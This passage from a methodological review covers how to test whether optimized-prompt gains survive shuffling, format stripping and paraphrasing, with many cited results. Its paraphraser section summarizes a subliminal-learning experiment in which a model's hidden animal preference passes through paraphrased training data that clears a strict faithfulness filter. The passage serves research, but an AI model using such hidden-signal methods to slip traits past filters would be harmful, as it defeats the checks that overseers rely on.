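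In the same study's optimizer records, phrases asking for reasoning were associated with a change in mathematics score that was 4.8 points worse. But in a small experiment, adding a structured request for step-by-step reasoning to a prompt for Qwen2-VL-7B raised the model's score on 25 GSM8K questions from 28% to 60%. The model and wording differed from those in the records, where prompts already averaged 97% on mathematics and had little room for improvement. The experiment therefore does not refute the association, but it shows that the association is a poor guide to what adding such an instruction will do elsewhere.

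## Shuffling words, sentences and sections

Shuffling, unlike deletion, keeps every piece of a text and changes only the order, so if the gain falls, part of the benefit depended on order. The size of the pieces determines which kind of order shuffling destroys.

| Pieces shuffled | What stays | What is lost | What a surviving gain suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Vocabulary and token counts | Syntax, and the spelling of words that span several tokens | The presence of certain tokens is enough |
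| Words | Whole words | Syntax, including what "not" or "before" applies to | The words work as keywords, or the reader reconstructs the sentences |
| Blocks of a few words | Short phrases | Most sentence structure | Short phrases carry the benefit |
| Sentences or lines | Each statement | Sequence, and links such as "then" or "this" | The statements work independently |
| Sections | Everything inside each section | Position in the prompt | It does not matter where the advice stands |

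*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) uses a milder edit that moves parts of a sentence without changing what makes it true. For example, "After the search, read the page" could become "Read the page after the search."

A text with three sections has only six possible orders, so a researcher can test them all. Ten sentences have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the researcher has to sample some at random and average their scores, as with paraphrases. Headings should move with their sections, and the slot for the question should stay where it is.

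### Prompts for retrieving facts

In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) used shuffling to study why some optimized prompts work on several models. They ran AutoPrompt on 41 relations, such as manufacturer or place of death. Each five-token prompt goes between a subject and a blank, which the model fills with one word. For the location of an organization, AutoPrompt on BERT-base, a small fill-in-the-blank model, produced "contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in".

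BERT-base completed 50.1% of about 25,000 test facts correctly with prompts found on BERT-base, and 34.8% with handwritten ones. On T5-large, the BERT-base prompts scored 32.3%, compared with 42.0% for prompts found on T5-large itself. Prompts from larger models tended to lose more accuracy when moved to other models.

To find prompts that transfer better, the researchers used one model to propose candidate tokens and another to choose among them. Prompts found using BERT-base to propose and T5-large to choose had an average accuracy of 29.5% over 15 models, compared with 26.9% for prompts found using BERT-base alone. Without the two models used in the search, the averages were 27.4% and 24.7%. Mixing models did not always help, as the table shows. Accuracy after shuffling is averaged over ten random orders and measured on the model used to propose the tokens.

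| Models used in the search | Average accuracy on 15 models | Share of real English words | Accuracy after shuffling | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 26.9% | 81.7% | 11.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.9% | 68.8% | 6.0% | 32.4% |
| T5-large | 18.9% | 71.9% | 15.1% | 36.0% |
| BERT-base and T5-large | 29.5% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 27.9% |
| BERT-base and GPT-2 medium | 27.0% | 88.6% | 9.5% | 24.5% |
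| T5-large and GPT-2 medium | 16.0% | 73.3% | 9.7% | 35.8% |

The prompts that transferred best came from BERT-base and T5-large together. They contained more real English words than prompts from BERT-base alone and kept a larger share of their accuracy after shuffling. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that prompts which transfer better are less sensitive to order.

The evidence for this is weak. Both sets of prompts scored 11.5% after shuffling, and the mixed set kept a larger share of its accuracy only because it started lower on BERT-base, at 41.1% compared with 50.1% for the other set. The standard deviations across shuffles, 6.2 and 7.4 percentage points, also exceed the difference between the two shares. The prompts from T5-large and GPT-2 kept 35.8% of their accuracy but transferred worst.

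Retained gain, measured from the handwritten prompts, is −1.5 for the BERT-base prompts and −3.7 for the mixed ones, which reverses their ranking by share of accuracy kept. In both cases, the shuffled prompts scored below the handwritten ones. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored about 27%, more than twice as much as either shuffled set.

The finding about English words has a similar exception, since the prompts from BERT-base and GPT-2 together had the most real words but transferred hardly better than those from BERT-base alone. The set that transferred best was less close in meaning to handwritten prompts than the BERT-base set, although the researchers had expected prompts that transfer well to be closer.

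Finally, they deleted one token at a time. Deleting the last token hurt the BERT-base prompts far more than deleting any other. The mixed prompts also depended most on their last tokens, but less heavily. The last token may matter most because it comes directly before the blank. Prompts found on T5-large were more robust to both shuffling and deletion, so the mixed prompts may get some of their robustness from that model. Rakotonirina and colleagues do not claim that any of these properties causes better transfer.

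### Keeping the last token in place

Nearly all current chat models read from left to right, so they predict the first token of their output from their internal state at the last token of the prompt. A full shuffle usually puts a different token in the last position, which can ruin the output even if the order of all the other tokens does not matter. The fixed-position variant keeps the last token in place and shuffles the rest.

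*Evil twins are not that evil* introduced this test because earlier order tests on garbled prompts had given mixed results. Ishibashi and colleagues found these prompts more fragile than handwritten ones, while *Prompts have evil twins* found that results differed between models. The new test used BLEU, a score for shared word sequences in which 1 means a perfect match, to compare the output with the original continuation. The average score was 0.03 when all tokens moved and 0.06 when the last one stayed in place.

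Fixing a token also leaves fewer tokens to shuffle, so the researchers ran a control that fixed a random earlier token instead. Fixing the last token still worked better. But the score was only 0.06, so the order of the earlier tokens must matter too, perhaps because shuffling tokens splits words into fragments. When a question follows the optimized text, the question and any closing words such as "Answer:" should stay in place.

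### Shuffled reasoning in current models

Recent experiments have mostly shuffled written reasoning about a particular question. Nobody optimized this text, but it raises scores enough that retained gain is easy to measure.

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave one model's written reasoning to a reader model, which had to state the final answer. The models came from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. On 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions, one reader scored 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. It kept 98% of that gain when the sentences were shuffled, 83% when blocks of three words were shuffled, and 57% when single words were shuffled. For the same pair of models on hard mathematics problems, the figures were 98%, 75% and 41%.

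Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no gain, so relevant vocabulary is not enough. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference on multiple-choice questions.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models answer from their own shuffled reasoning. These are the results for competition mathematics and programming:

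| Reasoning text | Math: OLMo-3.1-32B | Math: GPT-OSS-120B | Math: DeepSeek-V3.1 | Code: OLMo-3.1-32B | Code: GPT-OSS-120B | Code: DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% | 55.9% | 50.3% | 63.5% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 46.3% | 43.4% | 61.0% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% | 0.3% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 20.8% |
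| None | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 21.8% | 0.0% |

Shuffling lines lowered scores by less than half a point in mathematics, but by 2.4 to 9.6 points on programming tasks. The paper's summary reports the smaller loss without limiting it to mathematics. On programming tasks, shuffling words removed most of the gain for all three models. Word order matters more in code because rearranging the same symbols makes a different program.

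Copying also explains part of the mathematics results. The reasoning often states the final number several times, and shuffling whole words or lines leaves that number intact. When Chen and colleagues masked the answer in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%. When they also shuffled the lines, it fell only to 71.3%, so line order still mattered little.

In these tests, the reader had to answer immediately. If it can write freely, it may solve the problem again instead of using the shuffled text. Without any supplied reasoning, DeepSeek scored 46.3% on the mathematics problems when it could write freely and 0% when it had to answer immediately. The baseline and the shuffled text therefore need the same output rules.

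It is unclear how far these results apply to optimized prompts, because reasoning about one question contains facts and partial results that remain useful out of order, while an instruction such as "do not search again unless the first page lacks a date" depends on the order of its words.

### When the reader restores the text

A gain can survive shuffling even when the original order carried information, because the model reading the text can infer that order from the words and context. A surviving gain is therefore harder to interpret than a lost one, especially when the model is capable.

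In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) showed how strong this ability can be, although they scrambled the letters inside words and left the words in order. When GPT-4 rebuilt scrambled news sentences, it removed about 95% of the character differences from the originals. They also asked questions about scrambled passages and measured accuracy relative to a baseline in which random letters replaced the words. This is the same calculation as retained gain with a placebo, and GPT-4 retained 0.88 of the gain. On algebra word problems, scrambling every word of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2%, but GPT-3.5's from 52.8% to 29.9%. Both models received the same edit, so the difference reflects how well each model could undo it.

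Asking the reader to write out the original text is only a partial check. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) reports that models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly but fail to rebuild its exact order. A model that is forbidden to reason in writing may still restore the text internally. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that a model's internal representation of a scrambled word moves closer to the original word's representation from layer to layer, though less so when the scrambling is heavier.

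A better check is to shuffle another text that the reader needs to understand. Wang and Wei shuffled the questions and found that readers needed much longer intact blocks than they did with shuffled reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that readers can restore any shuffled text. However, a reader given shuffled reasoning still sees the intact question, which may help it guess the original order of the reasoning.

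Another option is to include instructions that make sense in two orders. "Check the units before the sign" and "check the sign before the units" contain the same words, so a reader who sees them shuffled can only guess which was meant. If the gain depends on such an instruction, restoring the word order cannot reliably recover it.

### The position of rules and sections

Shuffling sections leaves the sentences intact, so restoration is less of a concern. The test mainly shows whether the reader gives more weight to some positions. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) uses a simple version that moves the block of examples and changes nothing else.

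*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that timed out in four test cases because it tried to use file tools it did not have. An optimizer added a rule against this to the end of a section that opened with an emphatic instruction to read a file, but two of the four cases still failed. All four passed once the rule was at the top and worded more strongly. The paper concludes that position can matter about as much as content, but the rule's position and wording changed together. Testing both wordings in both positions would have separated their effects.

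Studies that randomize the order of rules have found that order matters to different degrees. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) shuffled lists of 2 to 12 constraints and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in whether models followed them. It also cites an earlier study in which order changed performance by up to 25%. In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which used lists of up to 128 rules, GPT-4o mini followed the last rules worst. Position may therefore matter more in long lists, though the studies also used different models and tasks.

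The best position for a constraint also depends on the model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that most models follow early constraints more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models follow late ones more reliably. An arrangement found by searching on one model could therefore work badly for another, even if both understand every rule.

### The order of examples

When an optimizer such as MIPROv2 puts worked examples in a prompt, their order may contribute to the gain. A researcher can measure this by comparing the selected order's score with the average score of several random orders, all on fresh tasks.

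In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues put four labeled film-review sentences in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models over 85% accuracy, and others gave about 50%, no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often.

Random reordering has a smaller effect in newer experiments. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on models including GPT-5-nano. On average, scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. If the scores are roughly normal, a standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of 24 orders, far less than the 35 points in the older experiment. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of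 examples (2.3 points compared with 2.0), though decoding noise may account for part of this.

Reordering can affect individual tasks more than it affects the average. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that reordering twelve examples left a model's average preference for the right answer unchanged. Some parts of the model favored late examples, but other parts canceled this out. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026), by contrast, tested eight random orders and found that Llama-3.2-3B answered a large share of the questions correctly in some orders but wrongly in others.

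Deliberately chosen orders can still greatly reduce accuracy. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave current models many labeled items to process together and controlled where the most common label appeared. For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements, and for some, including Gemma 4 26B, it differed by around 90. These items were the input to the task, not examples of how to do it, and random orders would rarely be so extreme.

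The order of examples can matter more as their number grows. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five random orders of up to 128 examples. On classification tasks, scores varied little between orders. When the examples contained worked reasoning, scores varied more between orders as the researchers added examples, both for a standard model and for one trained to reason. The researchers suggest that a model learns from such examples in sequence, as a student would from a course. Based on this idea, they developed a method that orders examples so that the topic changes gradually. It raised scores by up to 5.4 points on a mathematics task with 64 examples.

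Good orders are easy to find but seem specific to the setting. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on development questions, and the one that scored highest came within about 1% of the best possible accuracy on classification tests. When they moved the best order between two mathematics benchmarks, it did no better than a random one. Lu and colleagues saw the same problem between models, with one order scoring 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% on the next largest.

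## Stripping format and separating it from output rules

"Format" can mean the layout of the optimized text, such as its headings, bullets, capitals and delimiters (marks that separate its parts), or the form of answer the text requires, such as a JSON object or a number in a box. In the study by Giummarra and colleagues, the prompt that GEPA found for DeepSeek V4 Flash has lists of rules under headings, and many of those rules are about how to write the final answer. Removing the bullets leaves the rules in place, so it tests only the layout.

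### Removing the layout

1. Turn each heading into an introductory phrase, each bullet into a sentence, and each table row into a sentence that names the columns. Replace step numbers with "first", "second" and so on, because they state an order.
2. Put capitals and bold type into ordinary type. If the emphasis shows that one rule matters more than the others, say so in words.
3. Leave alone any exact strings that the reader has to produce, such as field names or LaTeX commands. They look like markup but belong to the output rules.
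4. Keep the statements in order and the text in the same message. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, moved 160 rules from the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, to the user's message. Depending on the model, this changed the share of rules followed by between −8.7 and +6.6 points.
5. Check every statement in the original against the new version, and compare token counts.

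Token counts will rarely match across formats. In Eliav's tests, the same facts took 26% more tokens in markdown than in plain lines, 22% more in prose and 37% more in tables. Neutral padding can reduce the gap. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) padded the text around each question this way and reports almost the same average sensitivity for all prompts (0.391) as for those within 5% of each other in length (0.394), so small remaining differences in length probably don't matter much.

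A milder edit deletes the markup symbols but keeps the line breaks. If the gain remains after this edit but disappears after the conversion to prose, it depends on the arrangement in lines rather than on the symbols.

The reverse test adds the same layout to an unoptimized text. Suppose an optimized prompt scores 68 with its layout and 65 without, while a hand-written prompt of similar length scores 60 in plain sentences and 63 with headings and bullets. The layout then adds 3 points to either text, and a person could have added it without any search. If the hand-written prompt stayed at 60, the layout would help only in combination with the optimized text. A one-line starting prompt won't work for this test because it has nothing to arrange.

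### Layout effects in older and current models

The best-known evidence that layout matters comes from older models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the separators, spacing, capitalization and option labels around solved examples and questions, but kept the wording the same. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks, and the median gap between the highest and lowest accuracy was 7.5 points. The largest difference they found, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. A layout that suited one model often did not suit another, as expected if layout acts as a quirk.

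Current models usually show smaller effects. Eliav had five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write essays while following 10 to 160 rules. In 25 of 30 comparisons, the share of rules followed differed by at most 2.1 points between markdown and plain text. The largest differences were 5.1 points in favor of markdown for Gemini and 4.8 points in favor of plain text for a Qwen model. Letter case seems to have even less effect on models that reason before answering. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that changing it shifted the accuracy of two such models by at most half a point.

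There are exceptions. With 80 rules, Gemini's compliance rate was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain lines, and 15.0 points lower when they were in a table. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only a leftover piece of what looked like the model's internal rule checking, so the layout of the instructions affected whether the model produced an answer at all.

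Layout also mattered more when models had to find facts in very long documents. Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models recalled nearly everything in every layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82% to 87% from the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with plain text. Optimized prompts are far shorter than those documents, so these results are a poor guide to what will happen when their formatting is stripped.

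These averages come from layouts that Eliav chose in advance. An optimizer can keep a layout because it happens to suit the reader, so the layout it selects could have a larger effect than the averages suggest.

### Gains from matching the grader

Output rules can raise a score by letting an automatic grader find or recognize right answers it would otherwise miss. This may have happened with Zhou and Cheng's prompt.

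Giummarra and colleagues examined this in detail for DeepSeek on MATH-500, where GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%. The grader took the last boxed expression in the response, tidied its LaTeX and compared it with the answer key. It accepted equal numbers but not every equivalent expression. GEPA's prompt requires the model to output only the box, give exact values instead of decimals (12π, not 37.7), and write multiple-choice answers as "(C)" instead of "C". It also has a few mathematical reminders, for example about surfaces in cylindrical coordinates.

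The researchers then checked every problem whose result had changed. GEPA's prompt turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and 4 right answers into wrong ones. In 6 of the 18, the model had already given an equivalent answer with the starting prompt, but in a form that the grader rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. In the other 12, it had used all 4,096 tokens without showing an answer. The researchers found no case in which GEPA's prompt corrected an observed mathematical error, although the 12 empty responses contained no reasoning to inspect.

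Accepting those 6 equivalent answers would reduce the gain from 5.6 points to 3.2, assuming the problems marked wrong under both prompts contain no other equivalent answers. The remaining 3.2 points are the 12 newly completed answers minus the 4 losses. The average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727, so the prompt seems to have helped mainly by getting the model to finish. That helps under this token limit but might not under a higher one.

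GEPA also raised Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy from 82.8% to 90.4% on the same problems, with a prompt that requires boxed answers in exact form and discourages exhaustive searches. One request timed out under each prompt, so timeouts do not explain the gain. The records are not enough to tell whether the model's reasoning improved.

A search can also produce a wrong convention. On HotpotQA, SkillOpt accepted an edit instructing DeepSeek to include qualifiers, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". The edit gained 0.8 points on the selection questions, but the resulting skill scored 6.2 points below the starting prompt on new questions. The rule may not explain the whole drop, because GEPA's prompt contains a similar rule and lost only 0.6 points.

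### Rescoring and sharing the output rules

The easiest check is to save the responses to both prompts and score them again with a more lenient grader, such as a program that tests whether two formulas are equivalent or a language model that compares each response with the answer key. If the gain shrinks, the part that disappeared came from correct answers that the strict grader had marked wrong.

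Output format can have a large effect on scores. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test of linguistic reasoning, compares answers with the key by position, so a missing line can make later answers count as wrong. Repairing such superficial errors raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0, but did not change the scores of runs that were already well formatted. A prompt that taught either model the required format could presumably raise its score by up to about 14 points without improving its linguistic reasoning.

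If the token limit cut off a response before the answer, rescoring cannot recover it, and both prompts need another run with a higher limit. A low limit can hide a gain as well as create one. In Han and Kim's HotpotQA experiment, 47% of responses to MIPROv2's prompts ended before an answer appeared. Raising the limit from 200 to 1,024 tokens increased accuracy with the same prompts from 40.6% to 63.9% but did not change accuracy with the starting prompt. This moved MIPROv2 from the worst of three optimizers to the best.

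A second check is to copy the output rules from the optimized prompt into the starting prompt and run the reader again. The improvement over the original starting prompt estimates how much the rules help on their own, and the rest of the gain comes from the other material or from its interaction with the rules. The reverse check is to delete the rules from the optimized prompt, as Kulin and colleagues did with SAPO's output-format segment, and see how performance changes.

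An output rule may change how well the model works as well as how the grader reads the answer, so the two checks can give different results. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Even without software that forces valid output, the request lowered the average accuracy of six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 points. Three recent closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, improved by 1.2 to 2.5 points on average.

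Part of the apparent loss came from grading. On MATH-500, the researchers' automatic checker kept missing correct answers in unfamiliar markup. When they switched to a language model as judge, the measured loss shrank. Some loss remained, so adding a strict output rule to the baseline may make it worse at the task. The optimized prompt would then seem to contain more useful advice than it does.

### Rewording and rigid grading

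Paraphrasing a prompt can leave a model's decisions unchanged and still break the format of its output. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury had eight small open models sort 4,000 news articles into four categories and return a JSON object with the category, a short quotation and a list of three phrases from the article. They compared one prompt with three rewordings. They measured semantic agreement, which is how often two prompts led to the same category, separately from execution agreement, which concerns whether the outputs obeyed all the rules.

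With Qwen2.5-7B, semantic agreement was 94% to 95% for all three rewordings. But two of them reduced the share of responses with readable JSON from 99% to 31%, and their execution agreement was 16% and 19%. Decoding noise can't explain the drop, because three runs of the original prompt all produced readable JSON for 98% of the articles. Five of the other models were much more stable. Olmo-3-7B was unstable in both semantic and execution agreement, but its categories also varied when the researchers repeated the original prompt.

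The rewordings may not have kept the full meaning. In the original prompt, the three phrases must form a list, and the two rewordings that Qwen failed on leave out the word "list". In the published example of a failure, Qwen wrote the three phrases without the brackets that JSON requires for a list. The omission does not explain all the results, since Llama-3-8B did badly with a rewording that kept the word and well with one that left it out.

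The execution-agreement scores are also hard to interpret. The published definition requires both outputs to obey the rules, but LFM2-8B scored about 70% when at most 26% of its outputs obeyed them. The score probably also counts pairs in which both outputs fail. The share of valid outputs is clearer, and for Qwen it fell from 50% to 1% and 8%.

If a grader rejects invalid JSON, paraphrases like these could erase a prompt's measured gain even though the model's classifications hardly change. Reporting answer accuracy separately from the share of valid outputs would reveal this, as would keeping the output rules word for word while rewording the rest.

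Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring causes much of the sensitivity to wording that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The usual scoring for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. With this scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

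A strict grader does not always cause this problem. On the MATH benchmark, where the automatic grader checked whether expressions were equivalent, rankings were about as stable as they were with the judge. The judge agreed closely with human annotators overall, but less closely on questions about stories, where the annotators disagreed more among themselves.

These results cast some doubt on the size of the older layout effects. Sclar and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, and their spreads were even larger when they required an exact match at the start of the response. Hua and colleagues did not rerun those layouts, but they tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the same generation of models. Using a judge reduced the standard deviation of its scores across templates from 14.1 points to 1.8.

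Wording still matters under lenient scoring. For 27% of the questions in the human check, some of the 12 templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one.

### Whether output rules count as content

A faithful paraphrase preserves output rules along with other content, and these rules can help any model that does not already follow them. That may be why DeepSeek and Qwen both gained from prompts full of such rules. But the rules add no knowledge of the task, just as telling a student to write 12π instead of 37.7 does not help the student find the volume of a cylinder.

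The value of such a rule depends on how the answer is used. A program that accepts only JSON needs valid JSON, no matter who or what wrote it. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an optimized prompt stopped a model from returning unwanted null values when it extracted data from a delivery note. That fix would help anyone who uses the data, whereas writing "(C)" instead of "C" helps only with a grader that distinguishes them.

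The grader also determines which output rules a search rewards. When Han and Kim scored any response that broke a stated requirement as zero, the share of strictly valid JSON responses with GEPA's prompts rose from 19% to 74%, while accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. A program that requires responses containing only JSON would need the prompts from this stricter search, despite their lower accuracy.

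## Choosing a paraphraser and checking that meaning is preserved

A paraphrase control compares an optimized text with rewordings that must change its surface features but keep its content. If a rewording changes the surface too little, it can keep the wording quirk that produced the gain, so the gain persists. The gain can also fall because the rewording changed the content, even if the exact wording never mattered.

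Suppose an optimized prompt for an accounting agent contains this invented rule: "If the two tables disagree by more than 5%, you must use the audited one and state which one you used." Here are three rewordings:

| Rewording | Five-word sequences shared with the original | Same meaning? | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Whenever the gap between the tables exceeds 5%, the audited figures are mandatory, and the answer has to name its source table." | 0 of 17 | Yes | The gain falls only if the wording mattered |
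| "If the two tables disagree by more than 5%, you must use the audited one and say which one you used." | 12 of 17 | Yes | The gain probably survives, whatever its source |
| "Whenever the gap between the tables exceeds 5%, the audited figures are preferable, and the answer has to name its source table." | 0 of 17 | No, the requirement is now a preference | The gain may fall even if the wording did not matter |

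The faithful paraphrase and the altered one differ by a single word, and both read well. Writing "5 percentage points" for "5%" would be another easy mistake, because it changes the rule whenever the tables contain percentages.

A paraphrase can also improve a text. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) reports that rewording prompts with models trained on specific types of paraphrase raised scores by an average of 6.4% in title generation and 6.3% in summarization. Such an improvement could hide the loss of a quirk. Subtracting the score change from paraphrasing a hand-written text helps to correct for this too.

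### People, translation and models

A person who sees a list of the text's claims, but not the text itself, can't copy its wording. In *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had 17 computer science students and faculty members write 50 stories this way, using outlines of AI-written stories. The new stories kept 94.1% of the outlines' content, but 20.1% of their own content was new, and the average length rose from 502 words to 837. People are more likely to embellish fiction than instructions, but a human paraphraser still needs to be told to add nothing.

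Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, and models built only for paraphrasing both take little compute but give the researcher little control over what changes. Rajendhran and colleagues measured how much of the content of AI-written documents survived several automatic edits by using a language model to list each document's points before and after.

| Edit | Cosine similarity to the original | Points kept |
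|---|---|---|
| Inserting invisible characters | 0.99 | 84% |
| Polishing | 0.99 | 83% |
| Encoder paraphrasing model | 0.98 | 83% |
| Back-translation | 0.95 | 77% |
| Decoder paraphrasing model | 0.95 | 66% |
| Sequence-to-sequence paraphrasing model | 0.91 | 62% |

Invisible characters can't change a document's meaning, so the 16% of points missing from the top row must come from the listing step, which gives somewhat different results each time. Compared with that 84% ceiling, back-translation lost a little content and two of the three paraphrasing models lost a lot. Their losses were also uneven, and in one group of 152 documents the decoder model kept only 34% of the points on average. The table does not show how much each method changed the wording, so the encoder model may have kept the content simply by changing little.

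Prompted language models are the most practical choice for long texts, because they can follow instructions about what to leave alone. *SkillScreen* (2026), a study of programs that detect malicious skill documents, used a model to reword every sentence but keep code, commands, file paths and identifiers. The same approach would keep output rules intact in an optimized prompt.

However, prompted models have their own paraphrasing habits. When Gemini 3.1 Pro paraphrased the outlines used to train IdeaLens, the average item became 21% to 26% longer, depending on the type of document. In a published example about the bond market, "barely adjusting" became "merely adapting", which loses the suggestion that the adjustment was incomplete. Using models from several companies, and a person for a small sample, makes it less likely that one paraphraser's habits will determine the result.

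### Keeping the paraphraser separate

The paraphraser should be neither the reader nor the model that wrote the optimized text. A model rewording its own text will probably return to phrases it favors and produce near-copies. In searches like Zhou and Cheng's, one model is both reader and writer, so the paraphraser has to be a model that the search doesn't use.

If the model that reads the text also paraphrases it, it may drop the content that helps it most. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports that when models repeatedly rewrote skill documents, the first content lost was what they would not have written themselves. Restoring that content recovered much of the lost performance. If a model drops a fact because it had not learned it, the gain will shrink and the change in wording will appear to be the cause. The models in that paper were revising skills rather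 than paraphrasing them faithfully, so strict instructions to preserve content may reduce the problem.

A paraphraser can also leave traces of itself that a meaning check does not detect. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) demonstrated this in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* with an experiment on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from seemingly unrelated training data.

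1. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, 15 or 16 times each.
2. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed paraphrases containing words related to the animal.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it 50 questions about its favorite animal, 200 times each.
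4. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy on paraphrases from GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction to love an animal.

Training on the dolphin lover's paraphrases raised the share of answers naming dolphins by 19.1 percentage points more than training on the neutral paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The 3.6-point effect for owls was not statistically significant. The preference also spread when the sentences insulted the animal, with increases of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles.

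This experiment tested training data rather than prompts. Fine-tuning changed the model's parameters over ten passes through 10,000 examples, whereas a reader's parameters stay fixed while it processes a paraphrased prompt. The experiment also used only one model, and no human checked faithfulness, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. It shows that hidden signals can pass a strict faithfulness filter, but it does not establish that paraphrased prompts carry them.

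The effect seems to depend on the text being written and read by the same model or close relatives. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that an instruction to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that a second copy of the model learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. Adding such a vector to a model helped it predict text that the same model had written under the corresponding instruction. The vector helped less reliably with text from a different model, probably because models represent the same concept differently. Using a paraphraser from another model family is therefore an easy precaution.

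### Measuring surface change

The usual measure of surface change is n-gram overlap, the share of the paraphrase's n-word sequences that also appear in the original. With n = 5, the near-copy of the accounting rule has an overlap of 12/17, or 71%.

Low overlap does not guarantee a thorough rewording. Replacing every fifth word breaks every five-word sequence but leaves 80% of the words in place. The share of single words in common and the longest copied passage are therefore worth reporting too. Averages can also hide passages that barely changed, so a long prompt needs a separate figure for each section that excludes the strings the paraphraser was told to copy.

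*IDEALENS* is a useful example of paraphrasing that combines low word overlap with high similarity. The system judges whether a person or an AI came up with a document's ideas, and Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on paraphrased outlines to keep it from learning writing style instead. They report a cosine similarity of 0.93 between each outline and its paraphrase, with only 4.2% of four-word sequences surviving. They also report a five-word overlap of under 1%, but that figure compares the paraphrase with the full document, and even the original outline shared only 3.6% of its five-word sequences with that document.

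They also checked the surface change with Pangram 4, a program that detects AI-written prose. Given outlines of a human document and an AI one, it ranked the two correctly 88% of the time using the original outlines and 73% using the paraphrases, where guessing would give 50%. So paraphrasing removed much of the stylistic information but not all. Pangram also rated nearly all the paraphrased outlines as AI-written, including those of human documents, which shows that paraphrasing replaced the original style with another.

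### Embedding similarity and its blind spots

To compare meaning automatically, researchers often convert each text into an embedding and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point the same way. Interpreting the cosine requires a baseline. In *IDEALENS*, 0.93 is informative because outlines of different documents of the same type scored only 0.39.

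Embedding similarity is good at finding passages that have disappeared or changed subject, but poor at detecting small changes that reverse a meaning. For 99.2% of the outline items, the most similar paraphrased item was the correct match. However, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its negation, but 0.96 with a version that added the harmless words "very well".

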